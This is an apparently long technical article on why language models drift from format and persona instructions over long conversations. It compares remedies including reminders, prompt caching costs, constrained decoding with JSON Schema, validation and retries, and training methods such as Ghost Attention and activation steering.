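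The anchor may last so long partly because a coding session rarely gives the model an occasion to break it. Messages about tests and file paths don't call for a favourite language, so few bad examples build up after the anchor. The model has to follow a JSON rule in every reply, so it has many more chances to break it.

The scores also depend on the judge. When five AI judges were used to measure the underlying drift in Sonnet 5, their scores differed even on its direction. The anchor's effect is much larger than that drift, but these comparisons used only one judge.

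### Do these results apply to format rules?

Ding and colleagues tested the two halves of the anchor separately, and each half restored only the behavior it addressed. With only the identity reminder, models again disclaimed preferences, but they obeyed an instruction to output one bare shell command only about 30% of the time. With only the shell example, they obeyed it about 95% of the time, but their answers about preferences were as far off as before. So we can't expect a reminder about a persona to fix a format. The example's success isn't surprising, because it demonstrated exactly the format the test required.

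A further experiment used four formats that the anchor never mentions: a table of comma-separated values, a short YAML file (another text format for data), a list of reversed words, and a JSON object. The researchers asked for each format in the current prompt, so the instruction was always recent. Claude Sonnet 5 wrote the replies, and a program checked them:

| Text added to the session | Passed directly afterwards, % | Passed about 100 messages later, % |
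|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 82.1 | 82.1 |
| The anchor | 95.0 | 85.4 |
| Placebo about unit conversions | 97.1 | 81.7 |

Here the placebo worked as well as the anchor, though it asked for bare unit conversions, such as "2000" for two kilometres in metres, and had nothing to do with JSON or YAML. Both effects had mostly faded after 100 messages. A recent exchange in which the assistant gave a short, exact answer seems to have been enough to produce the improvement. Without either text, most failures were correct answers wrapped in a Markdown code block, and an example of a bare answer would discourage that wrapping. The anchor's overall gain of 8.1 points narrowly missed statistical significance after correction for multiple tests.

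An earlier version of this experiment was abandoned as too easy because all 900 replies passed, with or without an anchor. Its prompts emphasized each format rule three times. The later prompts gave the rule once but also asked for more exact structures, so we can't tell how much of the difference in results came from the emphasis.

Choosing between a full restatement and a short reminder also matters less for most format rules than for personas. "Answer only in JSON" is shorter than any sentence that refers back to it, so a developer can just repeat the rule. The choice does matter for a three-page style guide, where the halves of the anchor suggest repeating the part that the model has been breaking.

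#### A reminder competes with the earlier replies

Robinette, Hard and colleagues (2026), in *We Are What We Repeatedly Do*, studied output constraints directly, using 28 instructions. Most were about form, such as "Respond in three sentences" or a rule to begin every reply with "Indeed". They built conversations of 10, 25 and 50 turns from stock questions and answers. They edited the assistant's earlier replies so that all of them followed the rule in one version and all of them broke it in another, and left the replies unchanged in a third. The tested model wrote only the last reply.

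All four models, from the Gemma and Llama 3 families, followed the rule most often when the earlier replies had followed it, and much less often when those replies had broken it. This difference mattered more as the conversations grew. Length can't explain it, because the 50-turn conversations averaged 4,745 tokens in one version and 4,865 in the other. The result supports the imitation explanation more directly than the experiments with running totals or those where a user contradicted the rule, because here the models had an ordinary format rule, and the histories differed in little except whether they followed it.

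When a reminder follows ten bad replies, the context still contains ten examples that contradict it. Correcting those replies in the stored history, or leaving them out, might help as much as restating the rule. Robinette and colleagues tried six remedies, including restating the instruction, and report improvements of up to 79%. That figure is the best result among the six, so a developer can't infer from it how much a reminder alone would help.

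### Where to put a reminder and how to word it

Most of these studies change a reminder's role and position together. Ding and colleagues compared the anchor, which they placed in user and assistant messages after the coding session, with the same identity text in the system prompt. The anchor scored higher on all four Claude models they tested. The gap was largest for Sonnet 4.5 (3.00 against 2.57) and was 0.15 points for both Sonnet 4.6 and Haiku 4.5. But the system prompt came before the session, so the anchor may have scored higher because it was closer to the question. The result is therefore no reason to prefer the user role.

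With Anthropic's mid-conversation system messages, a researcher could now separate the two by sending the same reminder at almost the same point, once as a system message and once as a user message. Until someone does, the better reason to choose the system role is that its instructions take precedence over the user's, though this may matter little if the user never asks for a different format.

Li and colleagues' results support repeating the constraint near the latest question. Mistral's older formatting software puts the system text there on every turn, where it serves as a reminder. The model may reply to this reminder, as Mixtral did when it answered a greeting with "Sure, I can do that". A late position also doesn't reliably override the user. When users had asked for a conflicting format, their text still influenced the failed replies more than the system instruction did, even when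 that instruction was moved to the very end.

Anthropic's advice to send reminders separately from the user's words makes sense outside tool use too. If an application appends "Answer only in JSON" to the user's question, the model may treat it as something the user typed. A reminder in its own message is also easier to find in the log.

The persona study and the anchor experiments both favour a reminder that describes the actual fault. For the planets application, the reminder might be "Your last reply had a sentence before the JSON. Send only the JSON object." A program that checks the format could fill in the details. These studies did not test such reminders with format rules, and they could backfire if the model began to apologize for the sentence. Attention boosts had a similar side effect, making one small model talk about its instruction more often.

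### Resupplying instructions automatically

A user may also set a rule partway through a conversation, where the developer's code has no copy of it to repeat. Hong, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Role-aware Heuristic Episodic Attention for Conversational LLMs*, built a system that looks for such rules and keeps them. On each turn it works as follows:

1. A small classifier, based on a model with 0.6 billion parameters, decides whether the user's message contains a lasting instruction. "Keep all future answers under 200 words" should count, but "Summarize this article in 200 words" should not.
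2. The system adds any lasting instruction to a list at the beginning of the model's input, and keeps it there for every later turn.
3. It compares the new question with the earlier exchanges. It includes the closest matches in full, adds the moderately close ones with the assistant's reply compressed, and leaves out the rest.

This raised Mistral 7B's adherence score from 5.76 to 8.18 on a test of lasting instructions, such as starting every reply with the letter "o". The score fell to 1.95 when the researchers removed the list of instructions but kept the selection of exchanges.

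That low score reflects instruction loss rather than drift. A rule about the letter "o" has little in common with a question about paint sets, so a search by topic tends to leave out the message containing the rule. The list mostly restores instructions that the system's selection had removed, so the gap between 1.95 and 8.18 doesn't measure how well repetition works against drift.

With the instruction list in place, the score was 6.63 when all the earlier replies were kept and 7.89 when they were all dropped. Removing the replies therefore added 1.26 points, more than the 0.87 that the list had added to the ordinary full history. The comparison is rough because the versions differ in other ways, including extra training to read compressed replies. But it agrees with the evidence that earlier replies make a model less likely to follow its rule.

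The list also sits at the start of the input, like an ordinary system instruction, so it isn't a late reminder. It mainly keeps rules from getting lost, as the separate list of constraints did in the compaction experiments.

In a separate test, the classifier found 89% of the lasting instructions, but about 38% of the messages it flagged were not lasting instructions. These false alarms did little harm. Adding one irrelevant message to the list only lowered the adherence score to about 7.7, while leaving out the real instructions lowered it to about 2. A developer who copies this design should therefore set the classifier to keep a message when in doubt. Hong and colleagues tested the system only on models with 1.7 to 7 billion parameters, which probably need more help than the largest ones.

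### Reminders that last one turn

An application that sends the same reminder on every turn soon has dozens of copies in its history. Deleting the old ones would spoil the cache, but Anthropic's single-turn system messages avoid the problem. The application marks them with a field called `clear_at`:

```json
{
  "role": "system",
  "clear_at": "next_user_message",
  "content": "Answer only in JSON, without a code block."
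}
```

The application adds this message after the user's question, and Claude receives it for that turn only. To apply the rule to the next reply too, the application adds a new copy after the new question and leaves the old one in place.

A few details can catch developers out:

- The application must resend old reminders exactly as they were. If the text contains a clock time or a count of remaining tokens, and the code rebuilds it for each request, the history changes and later reasoning blocks fail their check.
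- When Claude asks for several tools at once, all the results must go in one user message with the reminder after it.
- A reminder of this kind can contain only text, and it can't mark the point up to which Anthropic should cache the conversation. That marker belongs on the user message before it.

Anthropic presents the feature as a way to nudge an agent after each batch of tool results without the nudges accumulating. For a mode that stays on longer, such as standing permission to start several agents, it describes a short refresher "every several turns" and a notice when the mode ends. It gives no measurements of how well either pattern works.

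The persona reminders also lasted for only one reply, so a single reminder at turn 20 probably won't help at turn 25. The application should send a new reminder whenever the rule needs extra weight, which is every turn if a program reads the replies as JSON.

### What do the copies cost?

Suppose an application sends a 40-token reminder on each of 50 turns. If it keeps every copy in the context, the first request contains one copy, the second two, and the fiftieth 50. That makes 1 + 2 + … + 50 = 1,275 copies over the session, or 51,000 extra input tokens. If it keeps only the newest copy, each request contains one, and the total is 2,000 tokens.

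In general, a reminder of *r* tokens on each of *n* turns adds *r* × *n*(*n* + 1)/2 tokens in the first case and *r* × *n* in the second. This table also shows a reminder on every fifth turn, and an 800-token system prompt that the application repeats in full:

| What the application repeats over 50 turns | Extra input tokens, all copies in view | Extra input tokens, each copy in view for one turn |
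|---|---|---|
| 40 tokens, every turn | 51,000 | 2,000 |
| 40 tokens, every fifth turn | 9,400 | 400 |
| 800 tokens, every turn | 1,020,000 | 40,000 |

Whether these amounts matter depends on the rest of the conversation. If each turn adds 600 tokens of questions and answers, the 50 requests contain 765,000 tokens without any reminders. The 40-token reminder adds about 7% if every copy stays in the conversation, which most developers could accept. Repeating the 800-token prompt would more than double the input. In an agent, each batch of tool results leads to another request, so *n* is the number of requests, which can be far higher than the number of user messages.

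Prompt caching makes the old copies cheaper. Only 2,000 of the 51,000 tokens are new when the application sends them. The other 49,000 are repeats, which the provider can read from the cache if nothing before them has changed. The copies still take up room in the context, but only 2,000 tokens by the last turn.

#### Why editing the opening prompt is expensive

A developer might strengthen the original instruction instead of adding reminders, by changing "Answer only in JSON" in the `system` field to "Answer only in JSON, without a code block". This adds only a few tokens, but it can be the most expensive option.

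A model's internal state for each token depends on all the tokens before it, so a request can reuse cached results only if everything up to the cached point matches an earlier request byte for byte. Anthropic checks the tool descriptions first, then the `system` field, then the messages. Changing the `system` field therefore invalidates the cache for that field and every message after it, while changing the tool descriptions invalidates the whole cache.

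Suppose the planets application has reached its fortieth turn, with 24,000 tokens of messages in the cache. If the developer adds four words to the `system` field, Anthropic processes all 24,000 tokens again and charges the price for new input. If the developer instead adds those words in a system message after the latest question, the 24,000 tokens still come from the cache, and only the previous reply, the new question and the reminder need processing.

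Editing the opening prompt once makes one request expensive, after which the new version can be cached. An application that updates the prompt on every turn, for example with the current time or the number of questions left, pays the full price each time. Text that changes this often should go in a late message instead. Anthropic caches nothing by default, so an application that hasn't turned caching on pays the regular price for the whole conversation with every request, whether or not the prompt has changed.

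## When is a format better enforced by software or by training?

Even without drift, a model that follows a format rule in 98% of its replies has only about a 36% chance (0.98⁵⁰) of following it in all of its first 50. A person may not mind one lapse, but a program that expects JSON will hit an error in nearly two out of three 50-reply conversations.

An application can check each reply and request a new one if the format is wrong. A bad reply then gets through only if both attempts fail. If each attempt has an independent 2% chance of failing, this happens 0.02 × 0.02 = 0.04% of the time, and the chance that all 50 replies comply rises to about 98%.

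Drift makes the real gain smaller, because it concentrates the failures. Suppose a model never fails in its first 40 replies and fails 10% of the time in the last ten. Its average failure rate is still 2%, but with one retry the chance of 50 good replies is only about 90%. The retry also reads the same history as the failed attempt, including any earlier lapses, so it may well fail for the same reason. This table assumes a steady 2% failure rate and varies how often the retry fails too:

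| Chance that the retry also fails | Chance that all 50 replies comply |
|---|---|
| 2% (independent attempts) | 98% |
| 20% | 82% |
| 50% | 61% |
| 100% | 36% |

For some formats, an application can avoid this problem by preventing the model from producing an invalid reply in the first place.

### How constrained decoding works

Constrained decoding changes how software picks each token from the model's probabilities:

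1. The developer describes the reply in JSON Schema, a standard notation for the fields a JSON object must contain and the type of each value.
2. The software turns the schema into a grammar, a set of rules for which sequences of characters are valid.
3. Before each new token, the software uses the grammar and the text so far to work out which tokens could come next. It sets the probability of every other token to zero, which is called masking.
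4. It scales up the remaining probabilities so that they add up to 1, then picks a token as usual. If the allowed tokens had a total probability of *Z*, each one's new probability is its old one divided by *Z*.

Suppose a user of the planets application asks whether Saturn has rings, and the developer wants a single true-or-false field:

```json
{
  "type": "object",
  "properties": {"rings": {"type": "boolean"}},
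  "required": ["rings"],
  "additionalProperties": false
}
```

Ignoring spaces, only two replies fit this schema, `{"rings":true}` and `{"rings":false}`. The table follows the first of them with invented probabilities, and treats each field name as one token for simplicity:

| Text so far | Probabilities from the model | Probabilities after masking |
|---|---|---|
| (nothing) | `Yes` 60%, `{` 30%, `Saturn` 10% | `{` 100% |
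| `{` | `"rings"` 70%, `"answer"` 30% | `"rings"` 100% |
| `{"rings"` | `:` 100% | `:` 100% |
| `{"rings":` | `true` 76%, `"yes"` 20%, `false` 4% | `true` 95%, `false` 5% |
| `{"rings":true` | `}` 97%, `,` 3% | `}` 100% |

Even if drift raised the probability of opening with "Yes" from 60% to 99% by the fortieth turn, the reply would still be valid JSON, because the software masks that token every time. The mask allows both `true` and `false`, though, so the model can still give the wrong answer.

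The written instruction still matters when software enforces the format. *The Format Tax* (Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick, 2026) excluded from its tests the use of a grammar with no mention of the format in the prompt, because this produced incoherent output. According to Anthropic's *Structured outputs*, the API adds a system prompt that explains the expected format, so the model receives a description even if the developer forgets to include one.

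### What the providers guarantee

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all let an application send a schema with its request, using `text.format` in OpenAI's Responses API, `output_config.format` in Anthropic's API and `response_format` in Google's Interactions API. Anthropic added this late, with a public beta in November 2025 and general availability in February 2026 (Anthropic, *Structured outputs on the Claude Developer Platform*, 2025).

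OpenAI's *Structured Outputs* describes exceptions to its guarantee that replies will always follow the schema. If the model refuses a request for safety reasons, the refusal doesn't have to fit the schema, and OpenAI returns it in a separate field. If the reply reaches the token limit, the JSON may stop before its closing brace.

Anthropic lists the same two exceptions. Its API returns a refusal with the status code 200, which normally means success, so a program that checks only the status code will try to read the refusal as data. Anthropic also doesn't guarantee the capitalization of values chosen from a fixed list. If the schema lists "Conversation topic 3", Claude may return "Conversation Topic 3" without an error.

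Ted Sanders of OpenAI, whom Willison quoted in 2024, called failures under these settings "rarer but more catastrophic". A malfunctioning model can keep printing valid output without ever closing the object, for example by writing a string that never ends. The developer then waits until the request reaches the token limit and pays for the useless tokens.

A schema can also push a model into inventing data. If a user of the planets application types "thanks" and the schema requires the name of a planet, the model has to name one. OpenAI suggests telling the model to return empty values when the input doesn't fit. Google's *Structured outputs* tells developers to check the values in their own code, since a reply can match the schema and still be wrong.

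The providers support different parts of JSON Schema. The order of the fields also matters. Google's API has kept the schema's order only since Gemini 2.5, according to Google's *Improving Structured Outputs in the Gemini API*.

| Feature | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum or maximum for a number | yes | no | yes |
| Pattern that a text must match | yes | simple patterns | not listed |
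| Number of items in a list | yes | only a minimum of 0 or 1 | yes |
| Order of fields in the reply | as in the schema | required fields first | as in the schema |

OpenAI also has an older setting, JSON mode, which produces valid JSON but doesn't enforce particular fields. It returns an error if the word "JSON" appears nowhere in the context. This check catches the most obvious kind of lost instruction, but a user message from twenty turns ago that mentions JSON would satisfy it.

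On Anthropic's API, the first request with a new schema is slower while the grammar compiles, and changing the format setting during a conversation invalidates that conversation's prompt cache.

### Does enforcing a format make the answers worse?

In *Let Me Speak Freely?* (2024), Tam, Wu and colleagues started a dispute over format enforcement by testing five models on the same questions under looser and stricter format rules. On reasoning tasks, such as school-level maths problems, stricter formats generally lowered scores, and JSON mode did worst in most cases. On classification tasks, JSON mode was competitive with free text and sometimes better. The researchers suggest that limiting the possible answers prevented some errors.

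Some of the losses came from faults that a developer could fix. In a task that involved joining the last letters of several words, GPT-3.5 Turbo put the `answer` field before the `reason` field in every JSON-mode reply, so it answered before reasoning. Claude 3 Haiku scored 86.5% on the maths problems in free text and 23.4% when the prompt gave a JSON schema, but 60% of its JSON replies on that test could not be parsed. Broken JSON, which constrained decoding would have prevented, probably accounts for much of that drop.

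Tam and colleagues also tested OpenAI's schema-based setting when it was new. With the setting on, GPT-4o mini scored lower on the maths problems than it did with free text (91.7% versus 94.6%) but higher on the last-letter task (86.1% versus 83.1%).

*Say What You Mean*, a rebuttal Kurt wrote for the company .txt later in 2024, argues that the comparison between constrained and free replies was unfair. The company sells constrained-decoding software, so it has an interest in that conclusion, but later research partly supports it.

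#### The request or the mask?

Lee and colleagues tested six open-weight models on science, maths and logic questions to separate the effect of asking for a format from that of enforcing it. They compared free-text answers with answers in JSON, XML, Markdown and LaTeX. Asking for a format lowered accuracy by 3.9 percentage points on average, and enforcing it by masking tokens lowered it by another 1.6. Better masking software therefore couldn't have recovered most of the loss.

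Newer proprietary models mostly avoided it. With JSON enforced, Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 1.6 points higher on average than in free text, and Grok 4.1 Fast scored 4.3 points higher. GPT-5.4 nano also did well with JSON, but its score on competition maths fell by 59.4 points when the software enforced XML. A developer who needs an unusual format should test that format rather than rely on results for JSON.

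*Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) reports the reverse pattern. On 200 school-level maths problems, asking for JSON lowered scores only slightly or even raised them, and the grammar caused most of the loss. With the models' separate reasoning step switched off, the loss was 1.2 points for Qwen3 8B, 4.4 for gpt-oss-20b and 25.3 for Llama 3.1 8B.

Qwen3 8B was in both studies. Lee and colleagues found that its score on competition maths dropped by 9.1 points when they asked for JSON and by 15.6 when they enforced it. So enforcement lowered its score by about six points on hard problems and about one on easy ones. Differences in difficulty, prompts or software could explain this. Llama's 25-point loss is harder to dismiss, and it means that an average across models is a poor guide to any one of them.

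In *Constrained Decoding*, Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026) tested eleven open models with and without masking, keeping the prompt and expected output format the same. Masking matched or improved accuracy. They attribute most of the accuracy losses in earlier work to differences in prompts and formats.

They also proved that masking can't make a correct answer less likely if the answer fits the grammar and the prompt and preceding reasoning stay the same. In the Saturn example, the mask raises the chance of the complete reply `{"rings":true}` from about 15% (0.30 × 0.70 × 0.76 × 0.97) to 95%.

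The proof is narrower than it may seem. It counts a reply of "Yes" as a failure because a program couldn't extract the answer, although a person would accept it. It also holds the reasoning fixed, so it can't rule out harm when a model has to reason inside the JSON. Banerjee and colleagues (2025) proved that a grammar that allows only a finite set of outputs and leaves no room for reasoning limits what a model can compute.

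#### Letting the model reason first

Most of these researchers recommend letting the model work out its answer freely and format it afterwards. In one of Lee and colleagues' tests, Qwen3 32B's writing quality fell 6.8 points when it wrote directly in LaTeX, but only 0.5 when it wrote plain text first and converted it in a second request. Turning on a model's separate reasoning step also recovered much of the lost accuracy on reasoning tasks.

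*Thinking Before Constraining* (2026) describes a way to combine free reasoning with an enforced format in one request. The software lets the model generate without constraints until a chosen trigger token appears, then applies the grammar. If the trigger can also occur in ordinary reasoning, the grammar may be applied too early. Using only the token that ends a reply as the trigger avoids this, and the formatted answer adds only 5 to 20 tokens.

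Many developers instead put a `reason` field before the `answer` field. Claude outputs required fields first, so a required `answer` will come before an optional `reason`, the same fault as in the GPT-3.5 Turbo replies. Anthropic also warns that a field asking for step-by-step reasoning can trigger a refusal, and recommends asking for a short explanation.

Very small models may need the most caution. *The Constraint Tax* (2026) argues that producing the schema can take up a substantial part of the capacity of models with fewer than three billion parameters. The result can be a "wrong answer, valid schema", which is harder to notice than broken JSON.

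### Rules that a schema can't express

A schema controls the structure around a text much better than the text itself. In the planets application, the object might have an `explanation` field that holds a few sentences for the user. The JSON will stay valid for 50 turns, but the explanation can grow from 40 words to 200, become chatty or switch from French to English.

A schema can't require a friendly tone, a formal style or French, although a pattern could exclude Cyrillic letters. A pattern could also set a 50-word limit by allowing at most 50 groups of characters separated by spaces, but Anthropic warns that patterns with large ranges may fail. Even where such a pattern works, the software enforces the limit by ending the text after the fiftieth word, possibly in the middle of a sentence. A model that has planned a 50-word answer will usually write a better one.

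### Checking the reply and trying again

Software can still check many of these rules after the model replies. Anthropic's programming libraries combine the two methods. If a schema requires a number to be at least 100, most of the libraries remove that limit before sending the schema and mention it in the field's description instead. Those that validate replies then check the number against the original schema.

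For the 50-word explanation, the application could do the following:

1. Check why the reply ended. A refusal needs its own handling, and a reply that hit the token limit needs a higher limit.
2. Count the words in `explanation`, and run any other checks, such as language detection.
3. If a check fails, send the request again with a late message that describes the fault, such as "The explanation has 63 words. The limit is 50."
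4. Save only the reply that passes.
5. After two or three failures, stop and show an error or a standard answer.

The fourth step matters because a rejected reply left in the history would be a bad example for later turns. With newer Claude models, an application that deletes a rejected reply must also delete the reasoning block of any correction Claude wrote after seeing that reply. The application can avoid this by retrying from the original history, without showing Claude the rejected reply.

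If 2% of replies fail, allowing one retry adds 2% to the number of requests. If drift has raised the failure rate to 30%, allowing one retry adds 30%, and the extra requests come late in the conversation, when each request is longest. The user also has to wait for the check, because an application that shows text as the model writes it may have to take it back. A case study of the vendor .txt on the JSON Schema website also describes retries as slow, expensive and not guaranteed to succeed. These objections apply less to rules like the word limit, where .txt's alternative isn't much help.

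A second model can also repair the reply. Tam and colleagues had Claude 3 Haiku reformat replies with parsing errors, which improved the scores for JSON and YAML. They didn't test this in long conversations, but it could be particularly useful against drift. The repairing model needs only the faulty reply and the format rule, not the earlier turns that may have caused the error, so its failures should be less closely tied to the first model's.

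For tone and style, the checker has to be another model, and it will make mistakes. The AI judge in Canaverde and colleagues' 50-turn study would reject about one good reply in eight.

### Training against drift

Developers can't put every rule in a schema or a checking program, so it would help if models simply drifted less. Meta tried to train for this in 2023 with a method called Ghost Attention, described in its report on Llama 2. The researchers created the training data in three steps:

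1. They took an instruction for a whole conversation, such as a language to speak or a public figure to imitate, and attached it to every user message.
2. They had a chat model write the replies, which followed the instruction closely because each question came with a fresh copy.
3. They deleted the instruction from every user message except the first and trained the model on the result.

The model therefore learned to reply as if it had just read a reminder, although the instruction appeared only once. Meta reported that the trained model stayed consistent for more than 20 turns, but Llama 2 70B drifted within eight rounds in Li and colleagues' test. Meta tested whether the model could still refer to attributes such as a hobby or a public figure, which is closer to remembering an instruction than to obeying it in every reply.

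More recent training, such as Guo and colleagues' work on GPT-5-Mini, has improved how models prioritise conflicting instructions over several turns. We can't tell from this whether the model would follow a JSON rule for longer when no other instruction conflicts with it.

#### Steering every token

*DIAL* (October 2026) trains a small add-on that adjusts a model's internal state while it writes. The researchers start from classifier-free guidance, which combines the next-token probabilities with and without the instruction. A number α sets its strength:

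P(α) ∝ P(without)^(1−α) × P(with)^α

At α = 1, this gives the ordinary probabilities for a model that has read the instruction. A higher α exaggerates the instruction's effect. Suppose the instruction is to write like Shakespeare, and only two opening words are possible. "Hark" has a probability of 10% without the instruction and 40% with it, and "Sure" has the rest. At α = 2, "Hark" gets 0.4²/0.1 = 1.6 and "Sure" gets 0.6²/0.9 = 0.4, so the probability of "Hark" rises to 80%.

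Computing this directly means running the model twice for every token. The add-on learns to produce nearly the same result in one run. At each token, it predicts a direction and a threshold for the internal state. It moves the state in that direction only if the state falls short of the threshold, and only far enough to reach it. With the add-on, Gemma 2 9B kept 96% to 99% of its normal output speed.

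The researchers tested the method in ten-turn conversations in which every reply had to express a concept. AI judges scored this from 0 to 2:

| How the model received the concept | Turn 1 | Turn 2 | Turn 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written once, in the first user message | 1.44 | 0.64 | 0.20 |
| Steering at every token | 1.55 | 1.13 | 0.69 |

A model with no instruction scored 0.16 on turn 10. Steering had lost more than half its strength by then, even though the add-on had the instruction available at every token, so a fading prompt can't fully explain the decline.

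On this task, restating the concept in every user message recovered most of what the model had lost. It kept the score at 1.27 on turn 10, well above steering alone. Combining the reminder with steering raised the score to 1.62.

This add-on had learned only from single exchanges. The version trained with earlier turns in half its examples kept an overall score between 1.33 and 1.49 for all ten turns, while the original's score had fallen to 0.75. This score also counts fluency and whether the model did what the user asked. The longer training took 12 hours on one graphics processor instead of about four, a small increase for removing most of the drift.

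Longer training conversations didn't help every method. The researchers also trained a conventional add-on that reads the concept from a line at the start of its reply. When that line appeared only in the first reply, the add-on stopped following the concept from the second turn on, even after training on the longer conversations. The line had always come directly before the text it applied to in the training examples, so the add-on probably never learned to use a line from an earlier turn. Ghost Attention's training data did include examples with a gap between the instruction and the reply.

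All the ten-turn tests used concepts rather than output constraints. On single requests with rules that a program can check, steering alone did worse than the written instruction alone. Gemma 2 9B met every rule in 72.8% of prompts with the instruction alone, at most 53.8% with steering alone, and 76.9% with both at α = 1. Adding steering to the instruction didn't help Qwen2.5 7B. Steering was particularly poor at rules that required an exact word in an exact place. Steering also needs access to the model's internal states, so a developer who uses Claude, GPT or Gemini through an API can't add it.
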